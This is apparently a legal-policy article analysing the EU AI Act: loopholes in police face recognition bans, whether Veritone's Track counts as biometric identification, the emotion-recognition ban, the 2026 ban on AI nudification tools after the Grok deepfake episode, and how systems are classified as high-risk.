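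A rule against using any outside match would be hard to follow. Kade Crockford of the ACLU of Massachusetts told The Markup in *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition Despite Bans* (2021) that police often cannot tell whether someone used face recognition to produce a tip. Crockford worried that officers might ignore an ordinance that also restricted information from outside agencies. This is a good reason to exempt tips that police did not ask for, but it does not really justify exempting a match that a detective requested by emailing a suspect's photograph.

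The EU's ban on live face recognition has a similar gap. The European Commission considers a private body to be acting for the police, and so covered, only if the police instruct it on all major aspects of the task and supervise it. At Project NOLA, Lagarde decides who goes on the watch list, and officers cannot add or remove names themselves. A similar organization in Europe might therefore fall outside the ban, at least for alerts it sent on its own initiative.

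### Track under the EU definitions

If a European police force bought Track, whether the AI Act's rules on biometric data covered it would depend partly on which attributes the force searched for. Article 3(34) of the Act defines biometric data as personal data from "specific technical processing relating to the physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics" of a person. The GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, has a similar definition but also requires that the data allow or confirm someone's unique identification, which the AI Act does not. A measurement of body size can therefore count as biometric data under the AI Act even though thousands of people share it.

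Recital 15, in the Act's preamble, lists body shape, gait and posture among the features that software can use for biometric identification. The Commission's guidelines also give height and hair colour as bodily features by which a system might categorise people. But paragraph 277 of the guidelines excludes clothes and accessories, "such as scarfs or crosses", from biometric categorisation. That paragraph is about sorting people into groups, not identifying them, but clothes are not a characteristic of someone's body in either case.

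The table compares the EU definition with the two from New Orleans.

| What the software searches by | New Orleans, "facial recognition" (2022) | New Orleans, "characteristic tracking" (2020) | EU, "biometric data" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | Yes | Yes, as "any other trait" | Yes |
| Body size | No | Yes | Probably |
| Hair colour | Probably not | Yes | Probably |
| Clothing and accessories | No | Yes | No |
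| Make of car | No | Yes | No |

Most real searches would mix these attributes, as in "tall, grey hair, green jacket". The guidelines do not specify how much of a search has to be biometric. The natural reading is that any comparison of bodily features is enough. In that case, Veritone could easily get around the definition by switching off a few search fields and offering European customers a version that searches only by clothes, though it would be less accurate.

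To count as biometric identification under Article 3(35), software must use biometric data to establish who someone is, by comparing it with data stored in a database. Track does not name anyone, but the Commission says in paragraph 302 of its guidelines that systems for following people can also count, for example when they are used to see which way a suspect is running. It infers this from the exceptions to the live face recognition ban, which mention the "localisation" of suspects as well as their identification.

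Paragraph 309 makes this harder to apply because it treats a reference database as indispensable. Police who follow an unknown man from one camera to the next have no register of known people to compare him with. The stored footage could arguably count as the database. In its discussion of the Act's ban on scraping faces from the internet, the Commission describes a database as any collection of data, even a temporary one, organised for rapid computer search. Video indexed by Track would fit that description, but the Commission wrote it for a different prohibition. The Commission's example of gait recognition also compares CCTV video with "previously captured templates" and does not mention names.

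Tracking by body shape probably counts as remote biometric identification, and tracking by clothes alone probably doesn't, though neither point is settled. The ban on police use would not have applied to Track in May 2025 anyway, because the software worked only on recorded video, not in real time. Steelberg said then that a live version was less than a year away.

### Emotion recognition at work and in education

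The European Commission also interprets the EU's ban on emotion recognition as covering only systems that use biometric data, although the ban doesn't mention such data. Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act prohibits the sale or use of AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. It doesn't use the term "emotion recognition system", which the Act defines elsewhere as a system that works from biometric data. The Commission applies the same limit to the ban to keep it consistent with the Act's other rules on emotion recognition. The Court of Justice could interpret the ban differently.

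A call centre, for example, may not use voice analysis to track whether its staff sound angry, but it may run the same analysis on customers, such as to help employees cope with angry callers. It may also analyse staff voices for personal training, as long as the results do not reach human resources or affect the employment relationship. Analysing customers' emotions still counts as high-risk, and the ban on manipulative AI may apply in some cases.

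The ban does not cover inference from text alone. The Commission gives the example of software that judges an article's tone from its words. Typing rhythm is biometric, however, so an employer may not use AI to infer that an employee is angry from the way she types an email, but the ban does not stop the employer from using AI to infer this from what she wrote.

The Commission reads other parts of the ban broadly. "Workplace" includes recruitment, probation, volunteering and video calls from home. A company cannot avoid the ban by saying that its system detects an angry "attitude" instead of an emotion. The medical exception does not cover software that looks for burnout or general stress. But "emotion" does not include physical states such as pain or fatigue, so a system may warn a lorry driver who is getting tired. It also does not include visible expressions, so software may count how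 often a newsreader smiles, as long as it does not infer that she is happy.

The Act's preamble gives two main reasons for the ban. The science behind emotion recognition is doubtful, because people express feelings differently across cultures and situations, and even the same person is not consistent. Workers and students also have less power than the people who assess them. Only the second reason explains why the ban protects staff and not customers, since the software is no more reliable on a customer's voice. The distinction is fair in a shop, where an annoyed customer can leave, but less convincing for someone phoning an insurer about a rejected claim, who has little choice but to stay on the line.

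Neither reason supports excluding text. An employee has no more power over an employer who analyses her emails than over one who analyses her voice, and people's writing also varies with culture and mood. Covering text would extend the ban to much ordinary office software, which may be reason enough to leave it out, but the Commission's stated reason is consistency. A call centre that wants to monitor its staff could transcribe their calls and analyse only the transcripts. It would lose the tone of voice but keep every word, and on the Commission's reading the ban would probably not apply.

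A manager could also use software to rank employees by how often their callers end up angry. The software would infer only the customers' emotions, so the ban on emotion recognition probably would not cover it, even though an employee's job might depend on the ranking.

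## The EU ban on AI-made intimate images

"Nudifiers" are AI tools that turn a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic fake nude. The drafters of the AI Act's eight original prohibitions do not seem to have had them in mind. The European Parliament and Council filled this gap in July 2026 with a ban that depends on what a system can do as well as what its provider says it is for.

### Why the manipulation ban did not fit

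Six of the original prohibitions are plainly about other things: social scoring, crime prediction, scraping faces from the internet, emotion recognition, sorting people by biometric data to infer traits such as religion, and live identification. The other two concern influence over people's behaviour. One applies only to systems that exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability. The broader one, the ban on manipulative AI in Article 5(1)(a), applies only when five conditions are all met.

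The system must first use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. A nudifier does not use these on its user, because it provides the fake image the user asked for. The picture may deceive people who see it later, but the user decides whether to pass it off as real.

The next three conditions all depend on the system distorting someone's decision. The woman in the picture does not have to decide anything and may not know the picture exists, so a lawyer would have to look for a decision by someone else, such as an employer who believes the picture and dismisses her. That case might meet all three conditions. But a boy who shows his classmates a picture they all know is fake can humiliate her without misleading anyone.

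Only the fifth condition, significant harm, is easy to meet, so a lower harm threshold would not have helped. The ban covers only harm that results from a manipulated decision, and most victims of nudifiers are harmed in other ways.

The Commission's 2026 review of the prohibitions identified a potential gap for AI-made intimate images, according to the Portuguese government's summary, *Comissão Europeia publica relatório anual sobre a revisão das proibições*. Other EU laws applied, but mostly after the images had been made. AlgorithmWatch pointed out in *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) that laws such as the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, primarily address how such content spreads.

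### Grok and the amendment

In late December 2025 Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, gained the ability to edit pictures. Users soon created sexualised deepfakes of women and girls and shared them on X. *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) calls this an "avalanche". *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports thousands of nude images, some showing minors. Authorities opened investigations into X almost immediately. In early January Spain's youth minister, Sira Rego, asked the attorney general's office to examine whether Grok was committing crimes (European Newsroom, *Nudification blocks the EU's struggle for more safety online*). X later blocked Grok from undressing real people.

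The Commission had not included a ban on nudifiers in its proposal for the Digital Omnibus, which was mainly meant to simplify the AI Act. Nor did Grok immediately change its mind. When four MEPs raised the matter, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen replied that existing laws, above all the Digital Services Act, were already enough to ensure a degree of compliance, according to Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes*. (On the day the ban began to apply, she said that removing content after the harm is done was "not nearly enough".)

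Parliament and the Council went ahead anyway. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works against online child abuse material, wrote in *AI-generated child sexual abuse* that Grok had "galvanised legislators". In the Council, people called the proposal the "Grok amendment". The Council published its version on 13 March 2026, after Parliament had approved a similar one, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *European Council Adds AI Nudification Ban to AI Act Proposal*. The two institutions reached a deal on 7 May. Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, about six months after Grok's new feature appeared. That is very fast for EU legislation, probably in part because a bill amending the AI Act was already under negotiation.

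### Two tests for providers and one for deployers

The new Article 5(1)(ba) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video, audio or similar material depicting an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activities, without their consent. A separate paragraph, 1a, narrows the ban. Without it, the ban would cover a large share of the image generators on the market, since many can produce such a picture if someone tries hard enough.

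A provider breaks the ban by supplying a system whose intended purpose is to make such material, or one that meets both of two conditions. First, the system's design, training, capabilities or features make such material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification. Second, the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent that outcome and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

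A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material. This applies whether or not the system is lawful, and whether or not the deployer had to bypass its safeguards. An advertising agency that uses a poorly safeguarded image generator to make pictures of shoes does not break the ban, even if the generator accidentally produces a nude.

A ban based on intended purpose alone would have been easy to get around. The provider of a nudifier could have renamed it an "AI photo studio", removed the word "undress" from its website and called it a general-purpose editor. The provider of a real general-purpose chatbot could have made the same claim with more justification, because nobody designs a chatbot mainly to undress people. Under the second test, however they describe their products, both providers still have to ask whether users can predictably and repeatedly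 get the prohibited pictures and, if so, whether they have done enough to prevent this.

A provider must therefore make the output hard to produce or install adequate safeguards to fall outside the second test. Both reduce the harm, so even the easiest way to avoid the definition serves the purpose of the ban. This is rarely true of definitions based on a product's description.

"Reproducible" is the less certain half of the foreseeability test. It presumably excludes a result that nobody can obtain again, but the regulation does not specify whether a prompt that works once in fifty attempts is enough. At that rate, a service with millions of users would produce such pictures every day, even though a single user might give up before getting one.

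### Safeguards, circumvention and open weights

Recital 12 in the preamble to the amending regulation explains what the legislators expected of providers. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online edition of the preamble, recitals are not binding on their own, but courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles.

The recital suggests removing certain images from the training data, training a model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, detecting abuse, and letting people report it. Measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the prohibited output or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. The article itself is stricter, requiring safeguards to "reliably prevent" the output. The recital's standard is probably the workable one, since no known filter stops every attempt. But a provider cannot tell from either phrase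 what failure rate is acceptable, and measures adequate this year may fall behind the state of the art next year.

Providers must also anticipate circumvention that is reasonably foreseeable and happens "without significant technical modification". They should expect users to describe the picture as a medical illustration or ask for it in another language, since neither changes the system. Retraining the model on thousands of pornographic images, however, is surely a significant modification.

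Many real cases lie between these two, particularly with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A user may delete the line of code that calls a safety filter, or install a LoRA, a small add-on file that gives a model a new style or subject. The word "significant" could refer to the effort a change takes or to its effect on the system. Installing a ready-made LoRA takes a few minutes but can turn a harmless image model into a nudifier. The original provider should have anticipated that change if "significant" refers to effort, but is probably not responsible for it if the word refers to effect.

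Under the recital, a provider must take corrective measures when people get round its system's safeguards, but only measures that are reasonable given its "release and distribution strategy (such as open-source releases)". This is fair, because a company that runs its system through a website can watch for misuse and report on it, while a developer that has published the weights can no longer do this or withdraw the copies people have downloaded. It also means that a provider that publishes its weights has less to do after release, although it must still put adequate safeguards in place beforehand.

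It is also unclear whether the ban covers weights at all, because it applies to AI "systems". Writing on a Swedish digital-rights blog, Alexandersson (2026) explains in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa* that the AI Act's usual exemption for open-source software does not extend to prohibited practices. But Alexandersson adds that it is not obvious that distributing the weights alone counts as supplying a system.

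### What the ban leaves out

The ban on intimate images covers only realistic depictions. Under Recital 12, the person's face, voice or body must be realistic, but the scene need not be. A convincing nude of a politician on the moon therefore counts as realistic, while a cartoon of the same politician does not. The picture does not have to match the person's real body, so a provider cannot defend itself by arguing that the software invented what is under the clothes.

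The intimate parts are the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae. The ban does not cover a picture that shows none of these and no sexually explicit activity, even if the person in it is partly nude. It also does not cover pictures of people who do not exist. During the parliamentary debate, Michael McNamara, one of the MEPs responsible for the bill, stressed that it concerned photographs of "real people, not synthetically created people", according to Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*.

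The ban does not cover edits to an existing intimate picture, such as brightening a nude photograph or replacing its background, if they do not increase the exposure or change the nature of the sexual activity. This exclusion applies only to the edit, and other laws may apply to whoever took or shared the original.

The ban also does not apply if the person depicted consents, but the consent must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit, and it must cover the generation or manipulation itself. Agreeing to pose for a nude photograph is therefore not enough. The recital mentions clothes try-on and medical simulations as legitimate applications, and allows doctors to make such images of a patient who cannot consent, for instance in an emergency.

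A parallel ban, Article 5(1)(bb), covers child sexual abuse material as an existing EU directive defines it. It applies the same tests to providers and deployers, but consent is irrelevant and the material does not have to show an identifiable person. It makes an exception where national law recognises a "without right" defence, which includes police investigations and testing whether a system complies with the ban. The ban on intimate images of adults has no such exception, so testers would presumably need to use pictures of consenting colleagues.

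### Four examples

A dedicated nudifier app that advertises "undress any photo" meets the intended-purpose test, so its provider is in breach even if the app has some filters. A provider might try to avoid the ban by requiring users to tick a box saying that the person in the photograph has agreed, and then claiming that the app is meant only for consensual pictures. Under Recital 12, however, such systems are expected to collect and demonstrate the consent "of the depicted person", and a tick from whoever uploads the photograph is weak evidence of that consent.

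It is less clear whether the ban covers the app's users. Alexandersson writes that it also applies to private individuals. But paragraph 1a refers to use by a "deployer", and the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI in a personal, non-professional activity. A teenager who uses the app at home to turn a classmate's photograph into a nude image may therefore be outside the AI Act, though criminal law may still apply. The ban would still apply to the app's provider.

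Undressing people is not the intended purpose of **a general chatbot with weak filters**, so whether the ban covers it depends on the second test. If users regularly get nudes of real people by asking politely or rephrasing a refused request, the output is foreseeable and reproducible. The provider would then have to show that its safeguards were adequate, which would be difficult if competitors' chatbots refused the same requests. Grok, as it worked in early January 2026, would probably have failed this test. After that episode, providers of image editors cannot easily claim that they did not foresee the problem.

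An edit that puts a real person in a bikini usually falls outside the ban, because a bikini covers the intimate parts on the list. The ban does apply if the fabric is transparent or the bikini leaves the buttocks exposed, so a small difference in the cut could decide the result. Tech Policy Press reported that AI images of Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, in lingerie had brought the issue back into the headlines shortly before Parliament's vote. The new ban would not have covered those images unless they showed more than ordinary lingerie does.

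An AI-made bikini picture may humiliate the victim nearly as much as a nude, and the person who made it may have intended that. But a definition that covered "sexualised" pictures would have included swimwear advertising and much satire, or left providers to guess what a regulator considers sexual. The list of body parts leaves out some harmful pictures, but a filter can check for the parts it names.

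A developer who publishes an open-weight model with reasonable safeguards is probably not in breach if someone retrains it to undress people, because doing so requires significant technical modification. Alexandersson considers the person who retrains a model or makes a LoRA (an add-on file) for this purpose to be a provider in their own right. If that person then offers it to others as a finished app, the intended-purpose test applies. The outcome is less clear if they only upload the LoRA for free, because a LoRA may not be an AI system and the Act's definition of supplying a system on the market requires a commercial activity.

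The developer's position is much worse if nobody needs to alter the model to make such images. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, reports that a European watchdog tested nine leading image tools on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and found that seven would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt. Such a tool meets the first part of the second test without any technical modification, and meets the second part too if it has no safeguards.

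### Too narrow or too burdensome?

Some critics think the ban overlooks the businesses around nudifiers. For *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 MEPs and linked 50 of them, including 46 women, to deepfake pornography. That total includes leftover search results and pages whose content may no longer exist. The researchers found live manipulated images of eight MEPs, all women. The finding that matters more for the definition is that 22 MEPs appeared on "gateway" sites, which put a link to a nudifier next to a person's portrait or biography.

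A gateway site sends visitors to someone else's AI system and generates no images itself, so its owner is not a provider or, on most readings, a deployer. Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover these sites and the misuse of open-weight models, and they want app stores, payment companies and web hosts to have their own duties. They also object that EU law sets no fixed deadline for platforms to remove AI-made intimate images, whereas the United States and the United Kingdom require removal within 48 hours. Their case for covering gateway sites is strong, because many nudifiers operate from abroad and an EU authority may find it easier to reach the companies that send them customers. But links and payments fit awkwardly into a definition of an AI practice, and the Digital Services Act may be a better place to regulate them.

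The opposite worry is that the ban puts too heavy a burden on people who build general tools. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin-based group, strongly supported the ban but wanted it to protect legitimate uses and limit liability. The legislators respond in the preamble that providers of general tools need only "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, and that the ban does not stop anyone from developing a system's technical capabilities.

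This is a reasonable answer for a company that runs its own service and can watch what users do. It is less reassuring for a small developer who publishes a model and has to predict what a regulator will consider state of the art. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for a small or medium-sized one. Even with the lower maximum, a small developer faces uncertainty because the ban is partly a standard and not a precise rule. A precise list of required filters would have been easier to follow, but providers could have installed every filter on it and still left known workarounds open.

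### The first days of enforcement

The ban has applied only since 2 December 2026, and no authority seems to have announced a penalty yet. That day, the European Commission published draft guidelines on the new bans, which are open for comment until 8 January 2027 (*EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*). Until the Commission adopts a final version, providers have little beyond Recital 12 to help them interpret "reproducible" or "significant technical modification".

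The Commission also asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop the spread of nudifier apps. It sent these requests under the Digital Services Act, because an app store or search engine that only lists a nudifier does not obviously supply or use it in the AI Act's sense. So in practice the Commission has started with some of the intermediaries that the ban's definition leaves out.

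National authorities and the Commission's AI Office share enforcement of the ban. The AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and the Commission has supervisory powers over AI embedded in the largest online platforms. A case about Grok on X would therefore probably go to the Commission. A small nudifier app built on someone else's open model would normally go to a national authority, but in late November, 81 MEPs complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban. Belgium plans to give its telecoms regulator a central role, but The Brussels Times reported that its parliament had yet to pass the necessary law and had set no date for a vote.

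## What counts as high risk in the EU AI Act

The AI Act bans only a few practices. It allows a much larger group of systems, which it calls "high-risk", but attaches duties to them. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its training data, document how it works, make human oversight possible, and demonstrate all this before selling it. The category includes face recognition after an event, which the ban on live identification leaves out, and much of the software that employers, banks and schools use to make decisions about people. (OpenAI also has a "High" category, but it describes what a model can do, not what people use it for.)

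Article 6 sets the limits of the high-risk category, and a provider that keeps its product outside those limits avoids the duties attached to the category.

### Regulated products and listed uses

Article 6(1) covers lifts, toys, gas appliances, medical devices and other products that the EU safety laws listed in Annex I already regulate. An AI system is high-risk under this article if it meets two conditions. It must be such a product or a safety component of one, and the relevant law must require a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks the product before it goes on sale. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) predict that many smart home appliances will fail at least one condition.

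Article 6(2) covers particular uses of AI, which Annex III lists under eight headings: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A system in one of these areas is high-risk under Article 6(2) only if its specific use is listed. The list includes software that prices life or health insurance for individuals, but not software that prices car insurance. It also includes systems that score people's creditworthiness, but not those that only assess companies or only look for financial fraud.

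The Commission may add a use to Annex III only if the use falls within the annex's eight areas and poses a risk at least as great as the uses already listed. To cover a dangerous use outside those areas, Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act.

### What the provider says the system is for

Nearly every entry in Annex III applies to systems "intended to be used" in a certain way, so classification usually depends on the intended purpose that the provider states. Misuse falls outside that purpose, even when it is foreseeable. The ban on AI-made intimate images is stricter, because a provider can be responsible for foreseeable output that it never advertised.

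A provider could therefore try to avoid the category with one sentence in its terms of service. The European Commission tries to prevent this in its draft guidelines, published on 19 May 2026. It considers a disclaimer insufficient if the provider's overall presentation, examples or product positioning promote the excluded use. For example, an AI assistant is probably high-risk if the provider's terms forbid customers to use it for recruitment but the demonstration video on the provider's website shows it picking the best five CVs from a pile.

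If a provider presents a general-purpose system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission treats the system's intended purpose as including them. A chatbot marketed as "help with any task at work" could therefore count as high-risk because those tasks include assessing job applicants, even if nobody designed it for that. Providers will presumably respond by writing clear exclusions into all their materials.

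A provider that consistently excludes ranking job applicants from its chatbot's intended uses would probably keep the chatbot out of the high-risk category, even if some employers ignored the exclusion. An employer who used it to rank applicants anyway could become the provider of a high-risk system, because Article 25 transfers the provider's duties to anyone who changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. Those duties are a heavy burden for a company that did not build the chatbot and knows little about its training data. The original provider normally has to help by sharing documentation and technical access. But under Article 25 as amended in July 2026, the same exclusion also removes that duty if it clearly specifies that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one.

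### How the filter entered the law

Article 6(3) lets some systems out of the category even though their use is on the list. People often call it the "filter".

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no filter, so every system with a listed use was high-risk. The member states and Parliament considered this too broad. In December 2022 the Council proposed leaving out systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. Parliament's version of June 2023 limited the category to systems that posed a significant risk. A provider that thought its system posed no such risk would have had to notify a national authority, which could object within three months.

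In September 2023, during the negotiations, more than a hundred civil-society organisations, including European Digital Rights and Access Now, warned that this kind of self-classification would open a loophole. They argued that developers had an interest in deciding that their own systems were not high-risk, and asked legislators to return to the Commission's original wording. The final compromise kept self-classification and dropped the notification procedure, but replaced the open question of "significant risk" with four fixed grounds for exemption. It also made any system on the list high-risk if it profiles people.

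### The four grounds

A provider needs only one of the four grounds. The table gives examples that qualify and examples that do not, taken from the European Commission's draft guidelines or the Act's preamble.

| Ground | Meets it | Does not meet it |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving the result of completed human work | Flagging contradictions in a finished decision | Proposing a substantially different solution |
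| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Finding anomalies in a teacher's grading | Inferring criteria from old decisions and proposing a new assessment |
| A preparatory task | Giving a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions | Recommending how to decide the claim |

The Commission treats the four grounds for exempting a system from the high-risk category as exhaustive, so a provider cannot argue that its system is harmless for another reason, such as excellent accuracy. A system that meets one of the grounds can leave the category even if "certain risks might remain". This makes the filter easier to apply than a general test of significant risk, but it also keeps some harmless systems in the category and lets some risky ones out.

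But the filter is an exception to rules that protect fundamental rights, so the Commission reads each ground narrowly. It also reads them in light of the article's opening words, under which an exempt system must not materially influence the outcome of a decision. Because "materially" is a matter of degree, this reading brings back some of the uncertainty that the fixed grounds were supposed to remove.

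A provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk category just by requiring a person to approve its output, because the system's purpose stays the same. The Act already requires human oversight for high-risk systems. The human role matters only as evidence that the AI's own task is procedural, preparatory or a refinement of finished work.

None of the four grounds for exemption applies to a system that profiles people. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their performance at work, health, reliability or behaviour. AI systems always involve automated processing, so a provider only has to check whether the system uses personal data and whether it evaluates the person. For example, predicting from people's age how long they will stay in a job is profiling, but simply sorting them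 by age or height is not necessarily profiling.

### A hiring tool in three versions

Annex III includes AI systems for recruiting or selecting people, "in particular" to place targeted job advertisements, analyse and filter applications, and evaluate candidates. The provider of a tool that sorts job applications must determine whether the tool is an AI system, whether its purpose is on this list, whether it meets one of the four grounds for exemption, and whether it profiles anyone. The answers depend on how the tool sorts applications.

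**Ranking candidates.** The tool is high-risk if it reads each CV, compares it with the job description and ranks the candidates for the recruiter. It is an AI system because it infers the ranking from its input, and it plainly evaluates candidates. It meets none of the four grounds for exemption, since a ranking is an assessment and not preparation for one. It also profiles the applicants, because it uses their personal data to judge how well they would do the job.

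A tool that ranks job applicants can count as high risk even if the recruiter makes the final decision and can ignore the ranking. The Commission takes this position in its example of a ranking tool whose users may review and override its recommendations. A recruiter with 400 applications will probably read the top twenty carefully and barely look at the rest, so the ranking affects who gets an interview even if the recruiter never follows it exactly.

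A second version turns scanned CVs, photographs and old word-processor files into one standard format. If it only follows fixed rules that a programmer wrote, it may not be an AI system, in which case the Act does not cover it. If it uses machine learning to recognise text in a scan, it probably is one. The Commission reads "analyse and filter" broadly enough to include such a tool, but considers file conversion a preparatory task as long as the tool gives no weight to what it finds. The converter handles personal data but does not evaluate anyone, so it does not profile and can leave the high-risk category.

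The converter would lose its exemption if the provider added a feature that marked some CVs as "strong", and it might lose it if the provider sold the converter together with a ranking tool. The Commission assesses connected systems as a whole when their joint output materially influences a decision about someone. Otherwise, a provider could avoid the rules by splitting a ranking tool into five modules that each looked procedural. The same principle applies to AI agents that work together. Under the draft guidelines, a converter can stay exempt if it is "genuinely separable" and its output does not materially influence the decision. A converter that supplies the ranker with clean text is a difficult case, because the ranker would work badly without it.

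**Flagging departures from past decisions.** A third version examines an employer's hiring records, perhaps to check whether its recruiters have become less willing to interview older applicants. This is also a listed use because it concerns recruitment, but it may be exempt under the ground on decision patterns. Recruiters must complete their assessments before the tool compares them with earlier ones, and the tool may not propose its own. Anyone who wants to change a decision because of a flag must properly review the case, including the evidence the recruiter originally considered.

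In the Commission's example of an exempt tool, the records are anonymous and the tool is not used in current recruitment. The Commission treats the tool as high-risk if it also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conducted the interviews, because that is profiling. The profiling rule covers anyone the system evaluates, so it can apply even when the system produces no new information about the applicants.

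Many employers would want something in between, such as a warning that a recruiter has rejected a woman whose experience resembles that of people the company usually interviews. To produce that warning, the tool has to compare her with other applicants, which looks very much like evaluating her. The Commission accepts a tool that lets officials revisit completed eligibility checks and does not consider it profiling, but eligibility may depend mostly on fixed criteria, while suitability for a job is a judgement about the person. A cautious provider would use only anonymous data, but then the tool could reveal a bias without identifying the applicants harmed by that bias.

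The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* says many organisations had hoped the filter would take them out of the high-risk category, but concludes from the draft that it offers only limited relief in employment. The exempt examples support this. Software that schedules interviews, confirms that an applicant belongs to the bar, or sends an email acknowledging an application is useful to employers, but it is not what worried legislators. Some software that does affect who gets a job is excluded for a different reason. A tool that helps an applicant tailor a CV to a vacancy is not high-risk, because the applicant controls it and uses it outside the employer's selection process.

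The guidelines are not binding and are still a draft. The Act required the Commission to publish them by 2 February 2026, but the draft appeared more than three months after that date. The Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026). No final version seems to have appeared by early December.

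### Recording the decision

The provider of the file converter does not need permission to use the filter, but it must document its assessment before the converter goes on the market and register the converter in an EU database. The Commission expects the assessment to describe the intended purpose, explain why the use is on the list, say which ground applies and why, and explain why the system does not profile anyone. National authorities can ask to see the assessment.

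The Commission's proposal for the Digital Omnibus would have abolished the registration requirement. The European Parliament and Council kept it, calling it "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but shortened the form. A provider no longer has to summarise why its system is not high-risk or list the member states where it sells the system, but it still has to state which of the four grounds it relies on.

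A rejected applicant who looks up a hiring tool may therefore learn that its provider considers it "preparatory", but not why. This omission seems like a mistake, because the provider has to write down its reasons anyway and a short public summary would have taken little extra work. Authorities cannot examine every entry, and journalists, unions and competitors could have used the summaries to help find unconvincing ones. They can still notice when a product advertised as "finding your best candidates" is listed in the database as a procedural tool, but they will have to work out the provider's reasoning themselves.

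### The narrower "safety component"

For regulated products, the important term is "safety component". The original definition covered a component that either "fulfils a safety function" or endangers the health and safety of people or property if it fails. It did not explain what a safety function was. Regulation 2026/1744 kept both alternatives but specified that a component has a safety function only if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. The new Article 6(1a) adds that a system does not qualify if people use it solely for non-safety aspects of convenience, user assistance, performance, efficiency, automation or quality control.

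On its own, this change would have let a provider keep its product from counting as a safety component by describing it as a convenience. Article 6(1b) prevents that by including any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, whatever its purpose. The European Commission's draft gives the example of AI that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. Saving energy is not a safety function, but the AI is still a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide or start a fire. AI that only schedules the heating around a family's habits is not a safety component if the worst result of a failure is a cold living room.

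As with the ban on AI-made intimate images, a second test limits what a provider can gain by describing its product differently. The provider could redesign the gas appliance so that a separate mechanical valve cuts off the fuel whenever the AI fails. The AI might then no longer be a safety component, but the appliance would also be safer.

The amendment may have changed less than its critics feared or its supporters hoped, because the Commission's draft quotes the old definition but interprets "safety function" in almost the same words as the new one. However, the definition mentions danger to people or property, while Article 6(1b) mentions only "health and safety", so a convenience feature that could ruin a building's contents without hurting anyone may now be outside the category. A court could still read the two provisions together.

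Two other changes narrow the product route more clearly. A product no longer counts if it needs an outside assessment solely for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. The legislators also moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, where the Act's high-risk duties do not apply directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery rules, which must apply by 2 August 2028. Until it does, nobody can tell whether an AI-controlled industrial robot will face the same standard as before.

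### Later dates and older systems

The Digital Omnibus moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The European Parliament and Council gave two main reasons: the technical standards on how providers can comply were late, and many member states had not yet set up supervisory authorities. Under the old dates, companies could have faced penalties for failing to meet requirements that had not been spelled out in detail.

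The new dates also affect which systems the Act covers, because it largely exempts those already on the market when the duties begin. It will apply to them only if their design changes significantly after that date. According to the amending regulation's preamble, a provider that lawfully sells a single copy of its ranking tool before 2 December 2027 can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but a tool that only private employers use has no such deadline.

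The deferral gives providers 16 more months to release systems that may never have to comply. This matters less for software that changes often, since a "significant" change in a system's design ends the exemption. But the regulation does not specify whether retraining a model on new data counts as such a change. A provider might also put off an improvement, such as replacing a model that treats older applicants unfairly, to avoid bringing its product under the Act.

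### How many systems are high-risk?

In its impact assessment for the 2021 proposal, the Commission assumed that 5% to 15% of AI systems would be high-risk. Later studies have produced higher figures, but they measured different things.

appliedAI's *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022), by a German initiative that promotes the use of AI, asked 113 AI startups in the EU and concluded that 33% to 50% of their systems would be high-risk. The startups classified their own systems. According to the French technology site ActuIA, about a third considered their system high-risk and another 15% were unsure, which roughly explains the range. National AI associations helped to distribute the survey, and startups worried about the law were probably more likely to answer it.

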